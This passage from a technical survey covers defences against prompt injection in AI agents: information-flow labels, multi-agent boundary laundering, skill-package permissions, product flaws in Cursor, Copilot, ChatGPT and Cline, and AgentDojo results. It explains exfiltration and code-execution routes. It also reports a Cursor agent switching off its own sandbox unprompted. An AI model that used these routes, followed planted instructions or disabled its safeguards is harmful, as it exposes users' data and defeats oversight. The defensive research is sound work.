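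FIDES deliberately covers only direct flows. Costa and colleagues accept that someone who can see the sequence of tool calls may learn a little from it. They argue a stricter rule would in effect forbid the agent from writing anything public after reading anything secret.

Garby and colleagues developed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every step passes labels on. They prove a form of noninterference for all programs in the language, including those that run code a model has just written, and have verified the proof in Lean, a proof checker. The guarantee still allows information to leak through whether a program finishes. A developer who wants to treat an untrusted value as trusted must use an explicit command, which a reviewer can find and question.

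An agent written in LLMbda resisted attacks in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks. It also completed about as many tasks as CaMeL with its policies switched off. Strict tracking may therefore reduce task completion less than Costa and colleagues expected, although one set of banking tasks is a narrow test.

### Passing work between agents

Provenance can disappear when one agent gives work to another. In the earlier CapScope example, the runner could pass a planted notice to the orchestrator, which might then tell the patcher to act on it. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) show that this can also happen when every agent runs CaMeL, and they call it boundary laundering.

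In one example, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. One agent fetches the applicants' data from a database, an orchestrator has the data summarised, and a third agent sends the message. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database. CaMeL keeps the planted instruction away from the planners of the first agent and the orchestrator. But the orchestrator's program pastes the summary into its instruction to the third agent, which treats the orchestrator as its user and everything in that instruction as trusted. The third agent's planner reads the planted text and adds a step that emails the attacker.

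Multi-CaMeL fixes this by splitting each request that one agent sends another into a message and a set of variables. The receiving planner reads only the message. The interpreter blocks any request whose message depends on a tool's output, and the variables keep their tags when they are passed to the other agent. In the shop, the message might be "send the confirmation to the recipient provided", with the address in a variable still tagged "customer's message".

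Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several agents. They ran 949 attacked tasks with each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the separate CaMeL agents used boundary laundering. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, multi-CaMeL completed 3.2 percentage points fewer tasks than separate CaMeL agents, though the difference was under one point for the two strongest models.

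The experiments used no policies on data, so they tested whether planted text could add an action to a plan, but not whether a false address could misdirect an action already in it. Multi-CaMeL also misses the implicit flows that CaMeL misses, so untrusted text could influence a message that the interpreter treats as clean.

The design requires each agent to take instructions from only one other agent. Systems whose agents share a memory or write to one another as equals may have no clear point at which to separate instructions from data. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave such systems to later work, but suggest keeping tags attached to data on every channel through which one agent can influence another.

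## Do the permissions declared in skill packages restrict anything?

Provenance labels let a gate treat text from a stranger as untrusted. This is harder with skills, which people install from public marketplaces, because the agent is supposed to follow a skill's instructions even if a stranger wrote them. A skill can include a list called "allowed-tools". In the standard format, this list pre-approves tools for the agent to use while it follows the skill. It does not limit the agent to those tools, although the name suggests that it does.

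### What a skill package contains

The standard format is Agent Skills, which Anthropic introduced in October 2025 and released as an open standard two months later. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that several dozen agent products have adopted it, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex. The format's *Specification* defines a skill as a folder that contains at least a file named SKILL.md, which has a short header followed by instructions in ordinary language. The folder can also hold reference documents, templates and scripts for the agent to run.

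In this format, the header of the shop's refund skill might look like this:

```yaml
name: refunds
description: Checks a customer's claim against the returns rules and refunds the order.
allowed-tools: look_up_order
```

At the start of a session, only the name and description of each skill enter the context. If the model selects a skill for the task, the agent loads the rest of SKILL.md. It opens the skill's other files only when it needs them.

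The header can have six fields, and only the name and description are required. One optional field describes the skill's requirements, such as network access, in free text. No field lists the credentials, files or network addresses that the skill will use.

### A list that removes prompts

The specification describes the tools in the allowed-tools list as "pre-approved to run". It marks the field as experimental and warns that support may vary between products. Willison (2025) called the specification as a whole "quite heavily under-specified".

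Claude Code supports the field. According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, it runs the listed tools without asking the user during the turn that invokes the skill. The model can still call every other tool under the user's normal permission settings. The header above would let the shop's agent look up orders without asking the user, but it wouldn't stop the agent from issuing refunds or sending email, even though the tools for those actions aren't listed.

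Claude Code does have settings that restrict tools:

| Setting | Who writes it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| allowed-tools, in the skill | The skill's author | Removes prompts for the listed tools until the user's next message |
| disallowed-tools, in the skill | The skill's author | Withdraws the listed tools until the user's next message |
| Deny rule, in the permission settings | The user or their organisation | Blocks the listed tools, whatever the skill's header allows |

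A skill's author can use disallowed-tools to prevent accidents, but a malicious one will leave it out. The field is also not part of the standard. Deny rules offer better protection because the skill's author doesn't control them. According to Anthropic's guide to permissions, Claude Code enforces these rules itself instead of relying on the model.

Anthropic's documentation probably caused some of the confusion about allowed-tools. In the Chinese version of an earlier guide, Anthropic wrote that Claude could use only the listed tools while a skill was active, and recommended the field for read-only skills and security-sensitive work. Anyone who wrote a skill from that guide would expect a restriction that Claude Code does not currently apply.

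The list can even weaken a user's protection, because the person who writes the skill's instructions also approves its tools. Anthropic warns that a skill's list can give it broad access to tools. According to a May 2026 version of Anthropic's documentation, a list in a project's skill took effect only after the user confirmed that they trusted the project's folder. Claude Code now applies the list without this confirmation, even during automated runs. An organisation can make Claude Code ignore these lists and apply only the organisation's own rules.

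### What packages can do and what they declare

*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, October 2026) measured what skills could lead an agent to do and how much of this the skills declared. The study sampled 6,309 listings from the marketplaces skillsmp and ClawHub, leaving out the most popular skills and those that nobody used. A language model read every file in each package and labelled the kinds of access it found evidence for. An agent then ran all but three of the skills in a sandbox, whether or not they looked suspicious. A second model reviewed the records of most of these runs.

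| Kind of access | Share of listings |
|---|---|
| Running shell commands | About 50% |
| Reading files | 35% |
| Writing files | 31% |
| Connecting to the network | 31% |
| Using credentials | 13% |
| At least one kind classed as elevated | 70% |

Pandey and colleagues call these kinds of access "capabilities", but a package holds no permissions of its own. Its instructions are followed by an agent that already has the user's permissions, so a harmful skill can turn the agent into a confused deputy.

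The scanner classified only 5.4% of the listings as malicious or suspicious. Of the 1,621 listings with the most serious exposure, it classified four in five as benign. A marketplace that screens only for malice would therefore approve most of the packages through which a mistake or a later attack could do the most damage. The sample also included 628 listings with all three parts of the lethal trifecta.

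Only 770 of the 6,061 listings with a readable header (12.7%) declared an allowed-tools list. Pandey and colleagues compared these lists with the model's labels, using the five kinds of access that both could cover. In 457 cases (59%), the list left out something the package could do. In 304 cases (39%), it included something the package did not seem to need, and 157 lists had both faults. Only 166 (22%) matched. The comparison excluded credentials because an allowed-tools list cannot include them.

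The field is a list of approvals, so an author who leaves out the shell may want the user to see a prompt before the agent runs a command. The 59% therefore doesn't mean that most of these authors were careless or dishonest, but it does show that a reviewer can't use the list to find out what a package can do. Listing too much is more dangerous than listing too little, because it removes prompts for tools the skill doesn't need.

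The share of incomplete lists also differed widely between the marketplaces, at 88% on ClawHub and 31% on skillsmp, so the overall figure depends on how many listings came from each.

The access labels are another reason for caution. A model wrote them as free text, and the researchers grouped them afterwards. The manual checks they describe tested the verdicts about malice, not the access labels. Pandey and several co-authors work for Metano Labs, which built the scanner, and they had no outside data to check it against. The sandbox runs give only weak support. In 91 runs of skills with a list, the agent used at least one of the five kinds of access, and in 54 of these it used a kind the list left out. However, most skills ran once with no comparison run, so the agent might have done some of this without the skill.

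### Why phone apps make the opposite mistake

Earlier studies of phone apps, browser extensions and voice-assistant skills found that developers usually asked for more permissions than they needed. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference between these products and skill packages to enforcement. A phone blocks an app from using a permission it has not requested, so a developer who forgets to request the camera soon notices that it doesn't work. An unnecessary request for the user's contacts causes no failure. In a skill package, a tool that the author leaves off the list still works, so nothing prompts the author to add it.

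If harnesses began to treat the existing permission lists as limits, many skills would probably stop working. Authors would then have a reason to declare permissions they had left out, but they might also request ones their skills don't need, as app developers do.

### Proper for one task, excessive for another

Even an accurate and enforced declaration can allow too much for a particular request. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real skill called deep-work, which records a user's work sessions and charts them. When the user asks to see last week's chart, the skill also instructs the agent to send the report to an outside recipient on Telegram, a messaging service, and to collect details of the computer and its command history. A network permission would allow the Telegram message even though the user didn't ask for it. The same message would have been proper if the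 user had asked to share the report on Telegram.

Wu and colleagues therefore define excessive privilege for each request. For an action a and a request p,

excessive(a, p) = sensitive(a) ∧ (¬authorised(a, p) ∨ unnecessary(a, p))

Sensitive actions include reading private data, sending data out, running commands and making lasting changes. An action is authorised if the request covers its operation, data, destination and side effects. It is unnecessary if the agent can complete the request without it. An action is excessive if it is either unauthorised or unnecessary, so an unauthorised action is excessive even if the skill's procedure depends on it.

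SkillScope looks for such actions in four steps:

1. It builds a graph of the actions in the skill's instructions and scripts. A language model selects those that don't clearly fit the skill's stated purpose, or that may be proper for only some requests.
2. For each selected action, it writes user requests that should lead the agent to perform it.
3. An agent runs the skill twice for each request in an isolated environment, once intact and once with the action removed.
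4. A model judges whether the request authorised the action and whether the second run still did what the user wanted.

On 200 hand-labelled skills, SkillScope detected 95 of the 100 with excessive actions and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 100. Wu and colleagues then applied it to 68,312 skills from public marketplaces and confirmed excessive actions in 6,590 of them (9.6%). They manually checked 300 of the flagged skills and found that about 94% of the findings were correct. The 9.6% rate is much lower than the 70% of listings with elevated access in the other study, partly because SkillScope counts only skills that went beyond a particular request when they ran. The two samples also differ.

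SkillScope can rewrite a skill so that the agent performs the excessive action only when the user's request calls for it. On the 95 skills it had detected, this reduced excessive actions across the test requests from 472 to 54. The agent still completed all 249 legitimate tasks. It completed only 144 when the researchers deleted the actions instead, because many of them were appropriate for other requests.

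SkillScope's repair writes the condition into SKILL.md and separates the scripts into parts. However, this is not a gate, because the model still decides whether the condition applies and which part to run. In some of the remaining failures, the agent overlooked the condition among the skill's other instructions. The tests also did not include an attacker trying to persuade the agent that the condition had been met.

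### A file made of instructions

A customer's message isn't supposed to contain instructions to the agent, so the harness can treat the whole message as untrusted. But a skill file normally contains instructions, so a harmful step in the refund skill might look like another part of the shop's procedure.

Li and colleagues therefore consider injection through skills a harder problem than injection through ordinary content. A skill is useless if the harness marks it as untrusted and ignores its instructions, but if the harness trusts it fully, its author can direct the agent as if they worked for the shop. Scanning the scripts would miss most of the problem. Of the 6,590 skills in which Wu and colleagues confirmed excessive actions, 5,541 had them in the written instructions, 1,498 had them in code, and 449 of these had them in both.

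Attackers already use this route. Jiang and colleagues describe ClawHavoc, a campaign that put nearly 1,200 malicious skills on a marketplace and stole API keys, cryptocurrency wallets and browser credentials. Li and colleagues report another campaign that ran throughout July 2026, reached more than 1.7 million installations and collected credentials from developers' computers.

A skill can also become harmful after someone has reviewed it. In the marketplace study, 2,830 of the 2,871 listings that relied on outside software had at least one component without a fixed version. A new release of that component can change what the skill does, even if the skill's author changes nothing.

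A harness can limit the damage from a malicious instruction without recognising it, as CapScope did when it stopped every test attack planted in a skill file. But someone still has to decide what a newly installed skill should be allowed to do, and a reliable declaration of its permissions would help.

### What a binding declaration would need

Declarations can be binding. Skilder's server refuses any tool outside the roles an agent has learned. Li and colleagues give ChatGPT's plugins, which OpenAI shut down in April 2024, as another example. Each plugin listed its operations, and the model could call only those. For Agent Skills, a binding declaration would need three things.

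The first is a permission vocabulary that covers credentials and network access, preferably naming the specific credentials and addresses. "Shell" is a poor term for a permission because a shell command can read files, use credentials or connect to the network, so the vocabulary also has to describe what those commands may do.

Someone also has to compare the declaration with the package's contents, since the author may have left something out. Pandey and colleagues suggest that a marketplace or an independent assessor could write the profile and tie it to an exact version. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes a digital signature that covers both the declaration and the contents, so that changing either one invalidates it. The harness would reject an older signed version once it had encountered a newer one, to stop an attacker from bringing back a release with a known fault. A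 signature proves who approved the package, but the approver may have missed something.

Finally, the harness has to block every call outside the declaration. It also needs to sandbox the skill's scripts, because they can act without a separate tool call.

*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines a vocabulary of permissions for skills and enforces them. Each skill has a permissions file that can allow an action, deny it or require the user's confirmation. Actions are denied by default. For shell commands, a small agent reads the command and any scripts it mentions, then infers which permissions they need. The vocabulary covered 99.93% of the protected objects that the researchers found in 1,260 real skills.

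The results were weaker on Skill-Inject, a benchmark of attacks planted in skill files. The attack success rate fell from 36.7% to 18.0% for obvious attacks, and from 35.3% to 20.7% for attacks that blended into the skill's normal instructions. Token use rose by about a quarter. The agents completed as many ordinary tasks as before with two of the three harnesses and slightly fewer with the third.

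Pan and colleagues conclude from the failures that some high-risk permissions need lists of approved values. If a skill needs the network only to fetch exchange rates, a general network permission also lets it send data to an attacker. The shop's refund tool raised the same problem.

Permissions may also combine when an agent loads several skills. SkillGuard checks each action against one policy for the session, built from the workspace's defaults, the loaded skills' declarations and the user's approvals. Suppose one skill may read a password and another may connect to the network. Once both are in the context, the harness can't determine which skill's text led the model to make a call, so an instruction in one skill could lead the model to use the other's permission. Running each skill in a separate sub-agent with its own permissions would reduce this risk, provided the sub-agents can't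 freely pass data and instructions to each other.

### Where the proposals stand

Members of the Agent Skills community have made four proposals for new header fields to cover credentials, capabilities, required permissions and the environment a skill needs. Pandey and colleagues found all four still open on 28 August 2026, and none is in the published specification. A new field would restrict nothing unless the specification also required harnesses to enforce it.

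Some projects have started on their own versions. In February 2026, vincentkoc (2026), one of ClawHub's developers, proposed in *feat(capabilities): Initial capability manifest support (legacy + map)* that the marketplace record whether a skill uses the shell, files, the network, a browser or several other features. The proposal has no category for credentials. It also would not block a skill from publication, because the developer wanted declarations to be visible and valid before anyone enforced them strictly. It was still open in March. In *SKILL.md format specification with native Agent UI dashboard support*, kovtcharov proposes permissions such as "filesystem:read" and "network:write" for GAIA, an agent project from the chipmaker AMD.

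Separate vocabularies could mislead authors who expect a skill to behave the same way everywhere. Claude Code ignores header fields it doesn't recognise and reports no error, so a skill that GAIA limited to reading files could run in Claude Code without that limit.

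## How have gates in real products failed under prompt injection?

Many products have gates meant to restrict an agent, which a skill's allowed-tools list was never meant to do. Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly shown how planted text can cause harm despite these gates. Public databases list many of the flaws under CVE numbers, the standard identifiers for known software flaws. Most documented cases are demonstrations by researchers who told the vendor before publishing, but one, involving the coding agent Cline, reached ordinary users.

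### When the agent can change the gate's settings

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. In mid-2025, the agent could write ordinary project files freely but needed the user's approval to edit a dotfile, a file whose name begins with a dot and which usually holds settings. It did not need approval to create a new dotfile, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-54135 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. One such file lists the Model Context Protocol servers that Cursor uses and can include the commands that start them. If a project lacked this file, a planted instruction could make the agent create it and so run a program on the developer's computer without approval.

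The gate was not tamperproof, because the agent could write to the list that determined which tools it had. According to SecurityWeek, the research group Aim Labs discovered the flaw. Cursor fixed it in version 1.3.9, and the security company Tenable says nobody had exploited it before Cursor learned of it.

Three similar flaws followed. Geordie AI's *Technical Advisory*, MITRE's *CVE-2026-26268* and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-48124* (2026) describe them.

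| Flaw | Published | What Cursor's protection missed | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-54135 | August 2025 | Creating a settings file, as opposed to editing one | 1.3.9 |
| CVE-2025-59944 | October 2025 | The same file name with different capital letters | 1.7 |
| CVE-2026-26268 | February 2026 | The settings of Git, a program that tracks changes to code | 2.5 |
| CVE-2026-48124 | June 2026 | Commands in a Claude settings file, which Cursor also ran | 3.0.0 |

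Cursor seems to have been protecting a list of dangerous files, and each new flaw involved something the list didn't cover. The October flaw also shows that a gate has to compare file names the way the operating system does. Many computers treat two names that differ only in capitalization as the same file, but Cursor's check treated them as different.

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports seven such failures in four coding agents: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent stayed inside its sandbox but wrote a file that a program outside the sandbox later ran or trusted. For example, Cursor's Python extension ran a copy of Python that the agent had altered. The three work for Pillar, which sells software to monitor how files pass from agents to other programs, but the vendors confirmed the flaws. Cursor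 and OpenAI fixed theirs. The Next Web reported in July 2026 that Google considered the two Antigravity flaws hard to exploit and had not patched them.

An agent may also remove a restriction unprompted. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes a test by Forever Security in which a web page contained a hidden command for Cursor's agent. The agent asked to run the command, and the user approved with one key press. When Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. The command only opened the calculator, and the attack did not work every time. Cursor patched the flaw on 1 October 2026, three weeks after Forever reported it.

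The attacker in that test didn't need to know that the sandbox existed. The agent treated the refusal as an obstacle to a task the user had approved, and it could turn the sandbox off. An agent could do the same after a harmless command fails, so it must not be able to turn off its own sandbox, even where nobody expects an attack.

### When an allowed route avoids the check

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using an employee's emails and files. In January 2025, Aim Labs found that an outsider could extract some of this data by sending the employee one email, an attack it named EchoLeak. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes three protections that failed: a classifier that looked for planted instructions in incoming text, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a rule that let the chat window load images only from approved domains.

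Copilot had no tool for sending email, but displaying its answer could also send private data to an attacker. The answer could contain an image whose address included the data, and the chat window requested the image automatically. The list of approved domains should have blocked the request, but it included a Microsoft service that would fetch content from other addresses. The gate checked only the first destination, so the request could still reach the attacker's server.

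Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before Aim Labs published it, and customers did not have to act. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft also reportedly introduced options to restrict Copilot's use of external messages. Microsoft found no sign that anyone had used the attack against customers. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) also records no exploitation, but that assessment was made only three days after the flaw became public.

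A year later, the security company Varonis found another approved service that could carry data out of Copilot. According to TechRadar, the attack combined three flaws, one of them in Bing, and could expose a user's inbox and stored files after a single click. Microsoft patched it in June 2026. So fixing one approved service does not stop data from leaking if others on the list can also pass requests on.

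Lists of approved commands have a similar weakness. In one mode, Cursor's agent could run commands from such a list without asking the user. NVD's *CVE-2026-22708 Detail* explains that the check missed some commands built into the shell, the program that interprets typed commands. These built-in commands could change settings that affect how approved commands behave. Cursor fixed this in version 2.3, and MITRE's *CVE-2026-22708* records no exploitation as of 14 January 2026. Cohen and colleagues found that Codex approved one Git command because its name suggested it only displayed information, although some of its options have other effects. OpenAI patched the flaw and paid them a bounty.

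Checking a command's arguments would fix the Git case, but commands such as pytest, which run a project's code, still need the sandbox that Bouras and colleagues recommend. Even a sandbox may not cover a program that the agent did not start. Cohen and colleagues found that sandboxed agents in Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI could send requests to Docker, a background service with much wider permissions than the agents had. The sandbox limited the agent's process but not the work Docker did for it. A fix for this flaw is available.

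Forever's researchers found that the browsers built into Claude Desktop and Microsoft's VS Code confined a local web page to its project folder but did not apply that limit to everything the page could start. Codex had no such limit. In all three products, one click in a hostile project could expose passwords and access keys elsewhere on the disk. Codex and VS Code had no fix as of 29 October 2026.

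Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports because the user must first agree to trust the project. Gal Weizman of Forever replied that everyone clicks "Trust" because the tools are unusable otherwise. However, Anthropic accepted a report from another company a day after Forever's.

### The unauthorized Cline release

In December 2025, Cline's developers set up an automated job in which Claude analysed each new issue on the project's GitHub page. According to *Post-mortem*, the company's account of what went wrong (Rizwan, 2026), the job's GitHub permissions let it read the code and write on issues but not change the code. However, Claude also had access to a shell, and anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue for it to read. Rizwan says this was equivalent to giving every GitHub user a shell.

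The GitHub permissions did not restrict everything the shell could reach. The job shared a cache of temporary files with another job, which released new versions of Cline and had the credentials to publish them. The release job used the cached files without any check, so someone who took control of the first job could alter those files and run code in the second.

The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026. Cline did not respond until Khan published it on 9 February, and then removed the job within 30 minutes. While replacing the exposed credentials, the company deleted the wrong token for npm, the public registry where it distributes its command-line program. On 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, the open-source agent platform. That version was available for about eight hours.

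*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) dates the credential theft to 27 January. If that date is right, Cline could have prevented the theft by removing the job within three weeks of Khan's report. The same analysis finds the evidence more consistent with a research demonstration than with a malicious campaign. Rizwan reports that the release contained no malicious code and that nobody took users' data. Still, people received software they had not agreed to install, and the intruder could have chosen something much more harmful.

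Cline has removed the triage agent, and Rizwan says any replacement will be read-only, with no shell access. Jobs that handle publishing credentials no longer use the shared cache. Cline has also stopped using long-lived npm tokens, and each release now carries a signed record of the code and the job that produced it.

### When every step is permitted

The ShadowLeak attack used only actions that the user had permitted. It affected users who had connected Gmail to ChatGPT's deep research feature, which can work through a long research task on its own. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), instructions hidden in an email told the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox and open a web address that included that data. Reading the inbox and opening web pages were normal parts of the agent's work.

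This is Willison's lethal trifecta in a widely used product, and a gate that checked each step separately would have approved them all. The user's employer would also have had trouble detecting the theft, because the web request came from OpenAI's servers and might not have appeared in the employer's network records. For the same reason, a limit on the employer's network would not have blocked the request.

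OpenAI received a report of the flaw in June 2025 and fixed it in early August. There is no evidence of victims. Lockdown Mode now gives blunter protection by turning deep research off.

### When the harm is in the answer

The security company Permiso found that text added to an email could influence Microsoft Copilot's summary of it. In Permiso's tests, some summaries contained believable security alerts that the attacker had invented. *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) quotes the researcher Andi Ahmeti, who was surprised less by Copilot following the instructions than by how convincing the alerts looked in Copilot's own window. Users may believe a warning from their assistant that they would ignore from a stranger.

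A gate on tool calls has nothing to block here, because the user asked for a summary and Copilot wrote one. GCVE's *CVE-2026-26133* (2026), Microsoft's record of the flaw, classifies it as information disclosure and lists the app versions that need updating. It records no exploitation as of 16 March 2026.

Ordinary code can prevent some kinds of deception. In Forever's tests, a web page could make GitHub Copilot's browser display a false address, such as that of GitHub's login page. This is simple to fix because the browser can check which address it actually loaded, but it has no similar way to check whether a summary is true.

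Gates can still limit the harm from a false summary. If the summary persuades the shop's manager to ask for a £900 refund on the kettle, a gate that checks the payment record will refuse it. But the agent's gate is not involved if the manager types a password into the attacker's website.

### How common are planted instructions on the web?

Even if nearly all the known cases are demonstrations, attackers may be trying the same thing. In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for planted instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that saves 2–3 billion web pages each month. The researchers first looked for familiar phrases, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions. They then used Google's Gemini model to classify each match by purpose, and people reviewed the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless articles about prompt injection.

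Many of the real instructions were pranks, such as telling an AI assistant to change its tone. Other website owners wanted to influence summaries of their pages, promote their business or keep AI agents away. A few tried to steal data, and some tried to make an agent delete the user's files. Google considered these attacks unsophisticated and found little use of the methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

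Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication. But Google did not publish the number of cases, so the increase could represent many new attacks or very few. Google also searched only for known phrases, in an archive that leaves out most social media.

A web archive is also a poor guide to the risk for products like Copilot, because EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and the false alerts all depended on email, which Common Crawl does not contain. An attacker who wants one company's data has little reason to put instructions on a public page and wait for the company's agent to read it.

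### Repairs outside the model

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* (January 2026) gives recommendations from the company's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses. It lists three mandatory controls for coding agents: limits on network connections, a ban on writing outside the project folder, and a ban on changing configuration files anywhere.

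The rule on configuration files is stricter than Cursor's original protection because the agent may not change these files even if the user approves. The user has to edit them by hand. This is inconvenient for someone who wants the agent to set up a new tool server, but a careless approval cannot weaken the gate. Blocking writes outside the project protects other sensitive files, including some that run automatically when the user opens a terminal.

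For network connections, NVIDIA recommends a short list of approved destinations, with a person approving anything else. An organisation should also be able to set blocks on destinations that individual users cannot override. EchoLeak suggests that no approved destination should forward requests to an address the agent chooses.

The operating system needs to enforce these limits, because a harness can't control a program once it is running. NVIDIA therefore recommends, but does not require, putting the whole code editor in the sandbox, together with its tool servers, skills and automatic scripts. Cohen and colleagues' findings are a good reason to require it, since many of their attacks worked through helper programs that ran outside the sandbox.

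Most agent harnesses include a sandbox but leave it off by default, according to an August 2026 SC Media article by an author at the security company Sophos. The article adds that a sandboxed agent with internet access can still leak any secret it holds, so credentials need separate protection.

In one method, another program adds the credential after the agent writes a request, so the model never receives it. But if the model can choose the web address, it may still send the request, credential included, to an attacker. A safer design gives the agent a few fixed operations and lets a separate service make the whole request. The shop's service would hold the payment key and accept only an order number and an amount. It would look up the buyer's card itself, so the agent could not supply another account.

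## How well do gates hold in tests, and what do they cost?

The flaws in Cursor, Copilot and Cline show how gates can fail, but not how often. Most published rates come from AgentDojo, the benchmark used for the main AgentCap, FIDES and PACE figures.

### What AgentDojo counts

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark with four simulated settings, each with its own tools, user tasks and injection tasks. User tasks are ordinary requests, such as paying a bill saved in a file. Injection tasks are an attacker's goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The benchmark plants the attacker's instruction in data that the agent will read during the user's task. It pairs every user task with every injection task in the same setting.

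| Setting | User tasks | Injection tasks | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

*SecOPD* (2026) uses version 1.2.1, in which 560 of the 949 cases (59%) are workspace cases, compared with 38% in the original version. An average over all cases can therefore differ between versions, even if the gate and the model stay the same.

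After each run, ordinary code inspects the simulated accounts to determine whether the user and the attacker got what they wanted. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to have a language model judge the runs, because a successful injection might mislead the judge too. They use three measures:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
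- Attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

Other papers define these metrics slightly differently. In *SecOPD*, utility under attack ignores side effects, so if an agent pays the bill and then empties the account, the run counts as both a completed task and a successful attack.

A gate needs to be tested on ordinary tasks as well as attacks, because an agent that did nothing would have an attack success rate of 0%. In *CT0* (2026), one guard reduced successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 64, but it also reduced completed ordinary tasks from 23 to 13 out of 32. With a second guard, 2 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 tasks.

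Debenedetti and colleagues also tested a simple exposure gate. Before reading any untrusted data, the model chose the tools it would need, and the harness removed the rest. This lowered the attack success rate against GPT-4o to 7.5%, largely because many of the user tasks only involve reading, while the attacks involve sending or changing something. In 17% of the cases, however, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough for the attack, so the gate could not block it.

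### The results that made gates prominent

Two results from 2025 did much to persuade researchers that gates work. In the first, Shi and colleagues reported that Progent reduced the attack success rate on the AgentDojo benchmark from 39.9% to 1.0%, while utility stayed about the same. GPT-4o served as the agent and also wrote the policies. On the ASB benchmark, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%.

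The AgentDojo test was harsh in one respect, because Progent automatically approved every expansion of its policy. It was also slightly easier than the full benchmark, because Shi and colleagues left out two travel goals in which the attacker tries to steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. They argue that an attacker who controls the hotel's listing could lie in it, which would fool even a person. It is reasonable not to expect Progent to prevent this, but leaving out the two goals removes 40 of the benchmark's cases. They also corrected the scores for one Slack goal by hand, because AgentDojo counted a call as a successful attack even when Progent had blocked it.

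According to Narisetty and colleagues, with OpenAI's o3 model, an agent protected by CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the attacks that CaMeL is designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

A loss of seven percentage points is modest, but the size of the loss depends on the model and the tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave CaMeL to every agent in a multi-agent system and tested it on AssetOpsBench, the industrial maintenance benchmark. Task completion fell by an average of 21.6 points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. They also had to document the format of every tool's output, because CaMeL's planner writes its program before any tool returns anything. A shop would have to do the same for its own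 tools.

### When the attacker adapts

Progent's 1.0% and CaMeL's zero come from a fixed set of attacks that researchers wrote without knowing which gate they would be testing. A real attacker may know how the gate works and revise the attack after each attempt. Debenedetti and colleagues warned in 2024 that it is very easy to build a defence that stops any particular attack but fails against others, and they designed AgentDojo to let researchers add new attacks. Tests that adapted attacks to the defence have since overturned the results of twelve published defences, most of which relied on the model or on a detector.

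A fixed attack set becomes less useful as models improve, partly because developers may train new models on its examples. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran the multi-agent version of AgentDojo with no gate and found that 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Fable 5, and none of 949 against GPT-5.5. They warn that the zero doesn't establish general resistance, since stronger adaptive attacks have succeeded against every leading model in a large public test. But if no attack succeeds without a gate, the benchmark can't be used to measure whether a gate adds protection.

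Gates that run in ordinary code may be harder for an adaptive attacker to get past than detectors are, because persuading the agent's model is not enough. Few researchers have tested this, though Mellafe Zuvic made a small attempt with a 40-round test of ScopeGate. Shi and colleagues tried three attacks on the model that updates Progent's policy, including one from an automated attack generator, and attack success rose only marginally.

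### An independent test of Progent

Narisetty and colleagues repeated this kind of test in June 2026 with a much weaker model, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, which both ran the agent and wrote Progent's policies. They used the first eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings and paired them with every injection task. They left out the travel setting because the model kept getting stuck in long loops there.

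The researchers ran the standard attack with and without Progent. They also wrote an adaptive attack that targeted the model that updates the policy, trying to make the attacker's action look like a normal part of the task. The table shows averages over three runs of the whole study, and utility is the share of user tasks completed under the standard attack.

| Setting | Attack success, no gate | Attack success, Progent | Attack success, Progent and adaptive attack | Utility, no gate | Utility, Progent |
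|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

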